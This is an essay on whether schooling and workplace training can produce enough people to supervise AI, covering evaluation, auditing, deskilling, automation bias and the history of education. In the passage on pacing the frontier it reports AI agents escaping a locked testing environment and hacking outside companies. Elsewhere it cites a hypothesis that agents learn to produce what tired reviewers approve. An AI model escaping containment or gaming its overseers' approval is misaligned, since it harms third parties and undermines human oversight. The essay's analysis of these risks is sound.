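# Can education keep enough people able to supervise AI?

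## What supervising an AI system demands of a person

Supervising an AI system means directing it, checking what it produces, and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. A supervisor may also evaluate the underlying model or audit the organisation that runs it. Hospitals rely on human supervision when software reads scans, software companies rely on it when AI writes code, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. This work takes expertise, which people have mostly acquired by going to school, perhaps to university, and then doing the simpler parts of a job for some years. AI now does many of those simpler parts. Whether societies can still produce enough capable supervisors depends first on what the work requires.

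Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation names the people, trains them and gives them a place in its structure. Those people monitor the system and intervene when they see a reason to, some more closely involved in the work than others. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient. A system designer watches results across many patients for drift, a gradual change in the model's performance, and retrains the model. A compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts. The framework came out of a research seminar, and Gaube and colleagues applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It describes oversight but does not show that oversight works, and they list many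 ways it fails.

### Five jobs

The person supervising an AI system has to set its task. An engineer who asks an AI agent to change a company's billing software must decide what the change is for, which parts of the code the agent may touch and what would count as finished. This takes knowledge of software and also tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people learn by doing the work or working beside an expert. The engineer may know, for instance, that the finance team reruns old invoices at the start of each month, though nobody has written it down.

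Most people think of supervision as checking an AI system's output. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool marks suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding. The radiologist reads the scan, decides whether the tool is right and overrides it if not. To do this, the radiologist must be able to see a bleed the tool has not marked, and must also know something about how such tools fail, which is a separate competence. The commentary *AI In Dental Education* distinguishes a general understanding of AI from "AI critical appraisal", the ability to judge a particular output against the evidence, professional guidelines and one's own reasoning. Checking also takes time, and radiologists will rush it if their hospital rewards them for accepting reports quickly.

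People who test a model before release have to judge what it can do in general, rather than whether one answer is right. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models a large set of tasks that people have also attempted, and rates each task by how long people took. METR's latest published tests cover models already open to the public, while a developer's own testers do similar work with a launch deadline. Testers need enough subject knowledge to build hard tasks and recognise good answers, and they have to replace tasks as models become able to complete them. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), most of its original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, and the best models could already complete many of them, so METR had to build longer ones.

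An auditor judges an organisation as well as its AI. Between August and October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to estimate how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with some fifteen staff interviews and a review of internal data. Besides skill, the auditors needed Anthropic's consent to see the data, and Anthropic kept the right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence the auditors had found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly disagrees with the company. It accepts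 that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An auditor has to know the subject nearly as well as the people under audit to reach a judgement like that.

A supervisor must also step in when something fails. In the radiology example, a clinical lead who sees a pattern of errors suspends the tool for the affected conditions, tells the hospital's digital team and reports the fault to the vendor. Authority matters most here, since a junior doctor who sees the same pattern may have no power to switch the tool off. But while the tool is suspended, somebody must read the scans without it.

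The size of all five jobs depends on what the systems can do, and as of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the time a human needs to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the new figure at about a working week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, doubling about every 3.6 months. Progress is slower on tasks that a computer can't mark. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows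 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). So a person supervising an agent now faces a week's worth of connected decisions rather than a paragraph or a single scan, and the agent fails about half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. Automatic tests can catch some of those failures, but the person is left mostly with questions that have no answer key, such as whether the task was the right one and whether the result is useful.

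### Bainbridge's argument

The worry that automation weakens the people who supervise it is much older than current AI. Writing about industrial process plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate whatever a machine can do, leaving the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time watching may have become an inexperienced one. Worse, the operator takes over when something is already wrong, and so needs more skill than usual.

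Knowledge fades in the same way. People recall quickly what they use often, and operators come to understand how a plant behaves only by applying what they know and seeing whether it works. Bainbridge thought learners would mostly forget classroom theory taught without practical exercises, because they would have no framework to give it meaning. She therefore worried about later generations of operators. The automated systems of her day depended on the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and operators who had never run a plant by hand could not be expected to have those skills.

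Monitoring is also difficult. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if a company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the person monitoring it has no clear standard for deciding which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. She ended her discussion of training by suggesting that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

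Bainbridge's short paper relies on reasoning, supported by studies of vigilance and process control, and contains no measurements of a second generation of operators. Not all of it applies to AI. Much of the trouble in a control room comes from time pressure, and Bainbridge granted that people without it can be impressive problem solvers. A lawyer checking an AI-drafted contract can take the afternoon. Even without time pressure, though, a lawyer who no longer drafts contracts is losing practice, just as the plant operator did. A later review of three fields, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Gaube and colleagues describe the same dilemma for AI, since using it may erode the expertise needed to oversee it.

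### Four failures that look alike

If a radiologist signs off an AI report that misses a bleed, Bainbridge's argument may explain why, but there are other possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

The radiologist may once have been able to spot such a bleed but lost the ability through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. A younger radiologist may never have learned to spot one, because the tool marked the bleeds all through training. This is called never-skilling. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) makes this distinction and adds "mis-skilling", in which errors or bias in the AI teach the learner something wrong. A deskilled radiologist needs to practise the skill again, while someone who never learned it needs to be trained in it.

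The radiologist may also have had all the skill required but taken the lack of an alert from the tool as proof that the scan was clean. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or on the absence of a warning, without enough checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on it. People missed problems that the aid had not flagged (errors of omission) and followed advice that was wrong (errors of commission). Experts and novices both made these errors, as did individuals and teams, and training and instructions did not prevent them. The review predates today's language models, but its findings suggest a limit on what education can do, because a well-taught supervisor may still defer to the system. It also found a related complacency when several tasks competed for people's attention, which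 suggests that a lighter workload might help more than further training.

Finally, a skilled and sceptical radiologist may still not know what is going on. Human-factors researchers call this a loss of situation awareness. It can happen within hours, whereas deskilling takes far longer. If the tool breaks down mid-shift, whoever takes over has to find out which scans it had already read and which patients are most urgent. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Similarly, an engineer who returns to an AI agent's week of work without having followed its choices needs time and good records more than training.

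Unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task without automated help, distinguishes the four. Someone who is deskilled or never-skilled will do badly, and any older test results will show which it is. Someone prone to automation bias may do well alone and badly with the tool switched on. Someone who has lost track will do well after time to catch up. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) proposes periodic assessments of clinicians with the AI off, partly because good results with help can hide a weakness without it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) relays the case of a second-year resident, a doctor in specialist training, who struggled to explain the reasoning in their own flawless, AI-written note. A supervisor who saw only the note would have had no cause for concern. Error counts can mislead too. Abdulnour and colleagues cite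 a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. That result is equally compatible with students lacking the knowledge and with students having it but deferring to the model.

### "Education" and "enough"

If people need practice to keep a skill, education has to include workplace training and continued practice over a career, as well as school and university. Schools and universities are well suited to teaching codified knowledge, which teachers can pass on through texts and rules, but much tacit knowledge has come from work. A country could therefore have excellent universities and still run short of supervisors if its graduates never get to do the work that would finish their training.

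Whether there are enough people able to supervise AI depends on three things. One is how many there are, and the total can hide a shortage in a particular role. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference where submissions rose by 59.8 percent between 2024 and 2025 and the list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach a decision, grew by only 31.9 percent, so submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

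Supervising an AI system also takes skill. Gan and Gan use the term verification capacity for the ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated check. A reviewer may have this capacity for security holes in code but not for flawed statistical analyses, so the title "reviewer" doesn't show which errors a person can detect.

The last requirement is that enough trained people be ready in time. Gan and Gan consider an organisation that loses 10 percent of its verification capacity in each period, where newly started training takes four periods to count. The existing staff must cover three rounds of loss before the new training counts. To have 1 unit of capacity left at the end, the organisation must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37 units, which is 37 percent more than it needs at the outset. The figures are illustrative, and each organisation would have to measure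 its own rate of loss and training time.

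## The main answers and where they part

A society running short of people who can supervise AI can teach more of them, protect the work through which they learn, or find ways to need fewer of them. There may also be no shortage. Each of these four answers has able defenders, and they overlap. One of the economists most worried about the loss of beginners' work also thinks AI could help train experts faster. The AI executive who has argued at most length for slower development wants a system of audits that would need many more auditors.

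### Expand and redesign education

People who trust education to solve the problem can point out that schools have taught skills that employers wanted and few adults had before. Countries that once taught most children little more than reading and arithmetic later gave most a secondary education, and many now send a large share to university. Supervising AI may be another new and demanding skill that schools can teach, if governments pay for the places and teachers change what they teach.

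In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Luis Rayo, a professor of strategy at the Kellogg School, describes a bargain between beginners and employers. A junior lawyer can't afford to buy training from a law firm, so she gets it by doing routine work for less than the work is worth. AI now does much of that work at almost no cost, which leaves her with less to offer. In a formal model of this bargain that Rayo built with Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics, AI also makes a well-trained junior more productive, so the firm gains more by training her. If the loss outweighs that gain, Rayo looks to universities to produce graduates who can add more than AI produces alone and are therefore worth hiring from the first day. He argues that these students need general principles that apply to many kinds of work, because such principles put them in a better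 position "to direct AI and to judge the quality of AI's output".

Suppose an AI system drafts a company's accounts and books three years of subscription income in the first year. An accountant who knows why income belongs to the period in which the company earns it will object, even if she has never seen that mistake before, while one who has only learned to fill in last year's template may not. The principle will also remain useful when the company changes its software.

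Nobody learns to read a jury from general principles, though. Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* proposes copying hospitals, where residencies are built around learning. Residents examine patients, propose treatments and make real decisions from the start, while senior doctors coach them, explain their own reasoning and gradually allow them more freedom. In a law firm that used this model, juniors would no longer spend years reviewing documents. They would shadow negotiations, practise courtroom arguments and take over cases step by step, and a mentor would go through their choices afterwards. Junior consultants would join client presentations from their first day and later lead them.

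Entry-level jobs have always both got routine work done and prepared people for senior work. The proposal depends on separating the two. AI can take over the routine work while people still get the preparation, provided someone pays for it. American taxpayers help fund medical residencies through Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The Brookings op-ed proposes that firms automating entry-level roles pay into a common fund for residencies across industries.

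AI might also speed up training. According to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), the economist Christian Catalini thinks beginners can use AI as a "sandbox" for practice and might gain years' worth of experience in months.

One weakness of the comparison with hospitals is that a resident who examines a patient does work the hospital would otherwise have to pay another doctor to do, while an associate who watches a negotiation does not. Once AI does the drafting, a law trainee produces little that can be sold while learning, which is the same problem Rayo identifies.

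### Practice is the constraint

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), by Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person check the result. The cost of doing the task falls as computing gets cheaper, but checking takes human time and experience, so it becomes scarce. People gain that experience by doing routine work early in their careers, so a firm that automates routine work also stops producing future checkers. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop" and point out that the supply of experts shrinks just when their checking is most valuable.

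They also think expertise is being lost among senior staff, through what they call the "Codifier's Curse". Experts have an incentive to turn what they know into data for AI. For example, an experienced insurance underwriter who annotates a thousand old decisions for the company's model codifies tacit knowledge, but only the model learns from it, not junior underwriters. Eventually, they expect, a small group of people will set the goals and answer for the results, while machines do everything in between.

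Schools mostly teach knowledge that is already written down, and AI learns from the same texts. Catalini and colleagues argue that the knowledge that stays valuable is the tacit kind that people pick up at work. If they are right, an extra year of lectures would do little to teach juniors what they are missing. Catalini and colleagues expect the rewards to go less to people with the most formal education and more to those whose work is hard to measure, or who accept liability for what machines produce.

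Bainbridge warned that people who already have the skill may lose it while they supervise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using a coding agent also has to check its work. The agent produces plans, file changes and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps stopping to ask for permission. By the fiftieth request, the person is approving without reading much. Meanwhile, they get less of the practice in weighing evidence that maintains their judgement, and a beginner may never develop that judgement.

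Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop that did not exist in Bainbridge's control rooms. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems, so an agent whose supervisors are tired may learn to produce what tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and have not measured it.

Neither group of researchers thinks the decline is inevitable. Mitchell and colleagues would have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, and regularly do the underlying task without AI. Employers would also plant known errors in the agent's output, and a reviewer who missed them would get a break, a change of task or retraining. Catalini and colleagues recommend "synthetic practice", in which AI provides some of the practice people used to get from work. Both groups share the Brookings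 op-ed's view that judgement takes years of practice, but they differ from the educators on how much of that practice anyone can arrange deliberately, and on whether firms will make the effort when their competitors don't.

### Human skill will fall short anyway

Perhaps neither schooling nor practice can produce people good enough to supervise AI. Training a person takes years. If the time horizon of the best AI systems kept growing at its recent pace, it would double ten times during a three-year residency, from a week's work to about twenty years' work. Growth may well slow before then, but a teacher who plans the course today can't know what its graduates will have to check.

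Good behaviour by the AI might not be enough either. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. They warn that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

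Some who accept this argument want AI to help with the checking. Scalable oversight refers to methods, often using AI, that let people judge work they could not judge well alone. For example, one model might list suspected faults in another model's code for a person to examine. Catalini and colleagues regard AI-led checking as a tempting shortcut. They argue that models tend to miss the same errors, so one model's approval of another's work creates false confidence.

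Others want to slow AI development, or at least to be able to. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). By 29 July, more than 1,200 people from the leading AI companies, including senior executives, had signed it (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

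The blogger thezvi reprints the whole letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers write that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Society may need to buy time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. One signer, Dean Ball of OpenAI, said he did not know whether slowing would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it.

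Anthropic's chief executive, who had signed the letter, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should already be improving their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time. They can learn a great deal from today's models about how AI goes wrong, and he believes an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the danger.

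In November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, setting out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a model significantly more capable than its predecessors to improve the next one.

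Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible. He also thinks it undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, AI will do much good, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, welcomes most of the plan but wants AI research paused as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. His group estimates, with great uncertainty, that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, which the same modelling suggests delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

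A waiting period of a few months would do little to increase the supply of supervisors, because training a doctor or an engineer takes far longer. It would mainly give existing supervisors more time to examine each model. The rest of Amodei's plan would increase the demand for supervisors, so even those who expect human skill to fall short would need much more of it. His law would put evaluators inside every frontier company, as METR's staff were inside Anthropic this autumn, and testers on every frontier model.

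The best-known objection comes from David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules that suit them. He argued that a big laboratory with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of risk assessments and audits, but that the approach fails for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, relays his earlier reply, from September, that the laboratories are the frontier and should stop pretending to need anyone's permission.

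The signers of the open letter had already answered the September remark, since they think competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. The complaint about costs is harder to dismiss. Amodei writes about frontier companies and frontier models, so a law that kept to his wording might not affect most small firms. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. To address all of the danger, a law would have to cover those models too, which would impose the costs Sacks describes.

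### The alarm is premature

There may be less to fix than all this suggests. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that rising interest rates are a likelier reason than AI for the fall in hiring of beginners in AI-exposed occupations, where AI can do a large share of the tasks. They say that hiring in these occupations slowed before ChatGPT came out, and that young workers usually suffer most in a downturn. If they are right, trainees may get their chance when the economy improves, and a policy designed around AI would address the wrong cause.

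Both work for Google, which sells AI, but their argument depends on the hiring record. They offer reassurance only about what has happened so far, and they want economists to keep watching wages, job advertisements and the tasks that juniors do. They also agree that education and workplace training will need profound rethinking, especially if AI takes over tasks that people used to learn from.

A broader reason for calm is that societies have let skills fade before without coming to harm. Engineers once worked with slide rules, and clerks added long columns of figures by hand. Few people do either well today, yet bridges stand up and banks balance their books. People spent the effort they saved on something else. Mitchell and colleagues present a version of this argument for AI in order to answer it. In this version, people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines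 and autocomplete, so today's difficulties are transitional.

They answer that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The calculator comparison has another weakness, which is that calculators are almost never wrong, so nobody needs long division to supervise one. People can safely lose a skill once the machine is reliable enough that nobody has to check it, and agents that fail half the time on their longest tasks are not yet that reliable.

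Some people expect AI to become so well aligned with what its users want that careful supervision will hardly matter. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require human oversight now. But AI may still become trustworthy before today's experts retire, and a shortage of supervisors would then do much less damage.

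### The questions that divide them

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to accept for the sake of faster medical progress, and evidence won't settle that. Most of it depends on matters of fact:

1. How fast have societies raised the skills of whole populations, and could they do it again in time?
2. Do people become experts mainly through schooling or mainly through work?
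3. Is AI already removing beginners' jobs, or did employers cut back for other reasons?
4. Do people lose skills, or fail to acquire them, when AI does the work?
5. Can deliberate training replace the practice that people used to get from everyday work?
6. Who will pay to keep up skills that people seldom use but need when AI fails?
7. Can people, with or without AI help, check so much work from systems more capable than they are?

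## How fast mass education has raised skills

In 1910 fewer than one in ten American teenagers finished high school, and by 1940 about half did. This growth within a generation gives some support to the hope that schools and universities can produce enough AI supervisors. How much support it gives depends on how the expansion worked and what students learned. Economists have studied the expansion mainly to explain wages, and they describe it as part of a race between education and technology.

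### The race between education and technology

In 1974 the economist Jan Tinbergen proposed that the pay gap between educated workers and everyone else depends on a race between technology and education. Employers who adopt new technology tend to want more educated workers, a pattern called skill-biased technical change, while schools and universities turn out more of them. The gap widens when demand grows faster than supply and narrows when supply grows faster. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy applied this reasoning to American wages in 1992, and Claudia Goldin and Katz based their 2008 history of the twentieth century, *The Race between Education and Technology*, on it. *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz, 2020) extended the wage record back to 1825 and forward to 2017.

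Their model has two kinds of worker, college-educated and high-school-educated, and employers can replace one with the other only imperfectly. A hospital that is short of doctors can hand some of their work to assistants, but the fit gets worse with each task it hands over. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily employers make such swaps. If σ is 1.6, a 1 percent rise in graduates' relative pay leads employers to cut the ratio of graduates to other workers by 1.6 percent. Assume also that employers pay each group what one more worker of that kind would add to output. The ratio of the two groups' wages is then, in logarithms:

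log wage premium = (1/σ) × (demand index − log relative supply of graduates)

The demand index represents everything that raises employers' demand for graduates, above all technology. The terms are logarithms, so small changes in them are roughly percentage changes.

Suppose demand for graduates grows by 3 percent a year and their relative supply by 2 percent. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers, is 1.6, graduates' relative pay rises by (3 − 2) ÷ 1.6, or about 0.6 percent a year. That adds up to a little over 6 percent in a decade. If universities expand until supply grows by 4 percent a year, while technology advances at the same pace as before, relative pay changes by (3 − 4) ÷ 1.6, a fall of about 0.6 percent a year.

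Autor and colleagues estimate σ at about 1.62 for the United States between 1914 and 2017, and most other estimates lie between 1 and 2.5. Nobody can observe the demand index directly, so they assume that it followed a smooth trend and estimate the slope. Between 1939 and 1979 the relative supply of college workers grew by 3.1 percent a year and the college wage premium fell slightly. From 1979 to 2017 supply grew by 2.13 percent a year, and the premium rose from about 49 percent to about 96 percent. Putting these figures into the formula gives demand growth of roughly 2.7 percent a year in the first period and 3.3 percent in the second. Technology raised demand slightly faster after 1979, but the growth of supply slowed by more, and Autor and colleagues attribute 62 percent of the turnaround in the premium to that slowdown.

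The same slowdown shows in years of schooling. Americans born in 1876 had spent an average of 7.3 years in school by age 30, and those born in 1951 had spent 13.2, so each generation got about two years more than its parents. The average rose by only 1.1 years between people born in 1951 and those born 36 years later.

### The high school movement

In the United States, the number of high school graduates as a percentage of the 17-year-old population rose from 8.8 percent in 1910 to 16.8 in 1920, 29.0 in 1930 and 50.8 in 1940, and reached 77 percent by 1970 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *High school graduates as a percentage of the 17-year-old population, 1910–2010*). The change was faster in most places than these national figures suggest, because the South's growth came later. Goldin (1994), in *How America Graduated from High School*, found that most of the growth outside the South happened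 between 1920 and 1935, when the graduation rate in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania quadrupled.

Young people had good reason to enrol. In Education Next's *The Human Capital Century*, Goldin reports from a 1915 state census that each additional year of high school added more than 12 percent to a young man's earnings, almost double the return in 1955. Farmers gained as much as anyone. But the reward existed long before towns responded to it, so employers can evidently want a skill for generations without schools supplying it. Autor and colleagues show that clerks' pay rose relative to production workers' pay from the 1820s until 1914, as large enterprises wanted more clerks and few children could get to a high school.

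Schools also had to change what they taught. The nineteenth-century high school mostly prepared pupils for college, which meant Latin and often Greek. Employers wanted people who could type, keep accounts and write correct English, and some newer industries wanted craft workers who knew algebra, chemistry and mechanical drawing. According to Goldin, the share of high school pupils taking Latin fell from 51 percent in 1900 to 16 percent in 1934, when 17 percent took typing and 10 percent took bookkeeping. Schools also tried an industrial track but soon abandoned it. Firms and unions would not cooperate, and taxpayers suspected they were paying to train workers for particular companies. Taxpayers might raise the same objection if a state trained people to supervise one company's AI products.

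Local taxpayers paid for most of this. Goldin (1998), in *Egalitarianism and the Returns to Education*, estimates that there were perhaps 130,000 school districts in 1925, when the states and the federal government together provided barely 16 percent of school funds. A town whose residents wanted a high school could tax itself and build one, even if most voters in the state would have refused. Parents in districts too small to have a high school had to pay a neighbouring district to take their children. Nebraska in 1907 and Iowa in 1913 passed "free tuition" laws that made the home district pay instead. Goldin thinks these laws may have raised enrolment more than compulsory schooling laws did, since most of the latter let teenagers leave once they had a work permit and some basic education.

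Europe had much the same machines and offices but expanded secondary schooling far more slowly. In 1955 almost 80 percent of Americans aged 15 to 19 were in school, while only Sweden, out of twelve European countries, had more than 20 percent of that age group in full-time general education. Britain and France needed national legislation before they could pay for more places. *Why the United States Led in Education* puts Britain 35 years behind the United States by the mid-1950s. A rich country could therefore take decades to adopt mass secondary schooling, even when it could see what another had gained from it.

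More teenagers stayed in school where they had fewer chances to work. In 1924 more than 35 percent of young people in Idaho graduated from high school, compared with 20 percent in New Jersey, although a diploma was probably worth more in New Jersey. Goldin attributes the difference to the pay that pupils gave up, since a New Jersey teenager could earn good money in a factory and few in Idaho could. When the Depression wiped out teenagers' jobs, the industrial states caught up. If AI removes beginners' jobs now, more young people may stay in education because they would give up less pay. That would provide the students needed to train enough AI supervisors, but not necessarily the money to teach them. In the 1920s, cities absorbed more than 80 percent of the growth in enrolment by building new schools. From 1933 to 1937 new buildings took only 42 percent of the growth, and the other additional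 pupils crowded into existing schools.

### Where the teachers came from

Teachers have to know more than the grade they teach requires, and they must have learned it from someone who knew still more. Goldin (1999), in *A Brief History of Education in the United States*, uses this to explain why America had colleges long before most children finished primary school. The country also hired European academics and sent students to Europe.

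The high schools started with very few teachers. *Career Ladders and the Early School Teacher* (Labaree, 2024) describes a federal survey in 1894 that found 12,120 teachers in 3,964 public high schools, or about three per school. Figures in *Elementary and Secondary Education* (Stigler, 1950) imply that there were about 45,000 high school teachers in 1910 and about 315,000 in 1940, a sevenfold increase in thirty years, or between 6 and 7 percent a year. There were 22 pupils per teacher in both years.

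Many of these teachers had learned on an easier job. Mary Davison Bradford of Wisconsin first taught in a one-room country school in the spring of 1872, at twelve or thirteen, and returned to high school as a student that autumn. She later taught third grade, spent a year at a normal school (a college for teachers) and joined the staff of the local high school in 1876. By 1894 she was teaching at a normal school, and in 1910 she became superintendent of schools in her home county's main town. Labaree warns that such careers were exceptional, because successful teachers were the ones who published memoirs and most others soon left the profession. Still, a survey of the 1930–31 school year suggests that many high school teachers had moved from other teaching jobs. Of every 1,000 senior high school teachers, 205 were new to their post, and of those, according to Stigler, 92 came from a college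 or normal school and 86 from another teaching job.

Formal standards came later. In 1937 only five states required a new teacher to have four years of college, and by 1949 half the states did. The expansion therefore began with teachers who were often only partly trained. They improved with practice, and their replacements had more schooling.

The growth of the teaching profession may be a better guide to AI supervision than the growth in the number of pupils. Teachers judge people's work much as supervisors judge a machine's, and a country needs hundreds of thousands or millions of supervisors rather than half of every age group. The record on that scale is encouraging. But the profession grew by promoting people from simpler teaching jobs, such as those in country schools, where beginners could do real teaching and recover from mistakes. AI is taking over the simpler jobs that might prepare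 people to supervise it. It is also unclear who would teach the supervisors. In 1910 plenty of college graduates understood algebra well enough to teach it, but few people today have much experience of reviewing a week's work by an AI agent, and the agents they learned on will soon be out of date.

### Faster expansions

Governments have sometimes expanded education faster than the high school movement did. The GI Bill of 1944 offered to pay for veterans' education, and more than two million veterans used it to go to college. Goldin points out that the United States could make this promise because the typical eighteen-year-old had already finished high school, which was true nowhere else. A returning soldier could therefore become an engineer with four years of college, while in another country he might first have needed several years of school.

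In 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite, Congress passed a narrower measure, the National Defense Education Act. It funded student loans, graduate fellowships, and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Congress did not wait for wages to draw students into those fields, because it had decided that the country needed the skills for its defence. A government worried about AI could act on similar grounds.

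China's university expansion was closer in size to the high school movement, and several times as fast. In 1998 its universities admitted about 1.1 million new students. The government began expanding them the next year, and by 2005 they were admitting about 5 million. Graduates' difficulty in finding suitable work soon became a public worry, so it had proved easier to expand the universities than the number of jobs that used a degree.

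In both the American and Chinese cases, the level of education below had already produced many people ready for the next one. The same may be true of AI supervision, since rich countries have millions of graduates in law, medicine and engineering who could learn to supervise AI in their own fields without starting again. Retraining them would be the quickest way to get more supervisors in the next few years. It would not help with the next generation, who will need to train in those fields first.

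### Whether quality fell as numbers rose

Expanding education can add years of schooling without adding skill. Some rural children with no high school nearby stayed in the one-room common school well past the eighth grade. Goldin cites evidence that a year there beyond the ninth was worth about nothing in later pay, while a year in a high school was worth more than 12 percent. The two groups of pupils may have differed in other ways, but they were of similar age and spent similar time in class. The high school added a new curriculum and, usually, a teacher who knew it.

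There is little evidence on the quality of the high schools themselves. Few test results from the period survive, and Goldin had no direct information on how the standard of teaching changed between 1910 and 1940. The share of public school ninth graders who went on to graduate rose from 54 percent for those who started in 1919 to 66 percent for those who started in 1929. This does not suggest that the new pupils were unable to do the work, but it could also mean that schools had become easier.

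The best evidence on colleges comes from Carneiro and Lee's *Trends in Quality-Adjusted Skill Premia in the United States, 1960-2000* (2011), which found that rising enrolment lowered the average quality of college graduates between 1960 and 2000, reducing the college premium by 6 percentage points. This effect is modest compared with the growth in the premium, which roughly doubled after 1979.

A fall in the average also does not have to mean fewer capable people. Suppose a university produces 100 engineers a year, of whom 40 could find a subtle mistake in the design of a bridge. It then doubles its intake, and 60 out of 200 could find the mistake. The average graduate is now worse at checking bridges, but the university produces 50 percent more competent checkers each year. However, an employer who trusts the degree is now right only 30 percent of the time, down from 40 percent. An expansion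 like this needs better tests so that employers can identify the 60.

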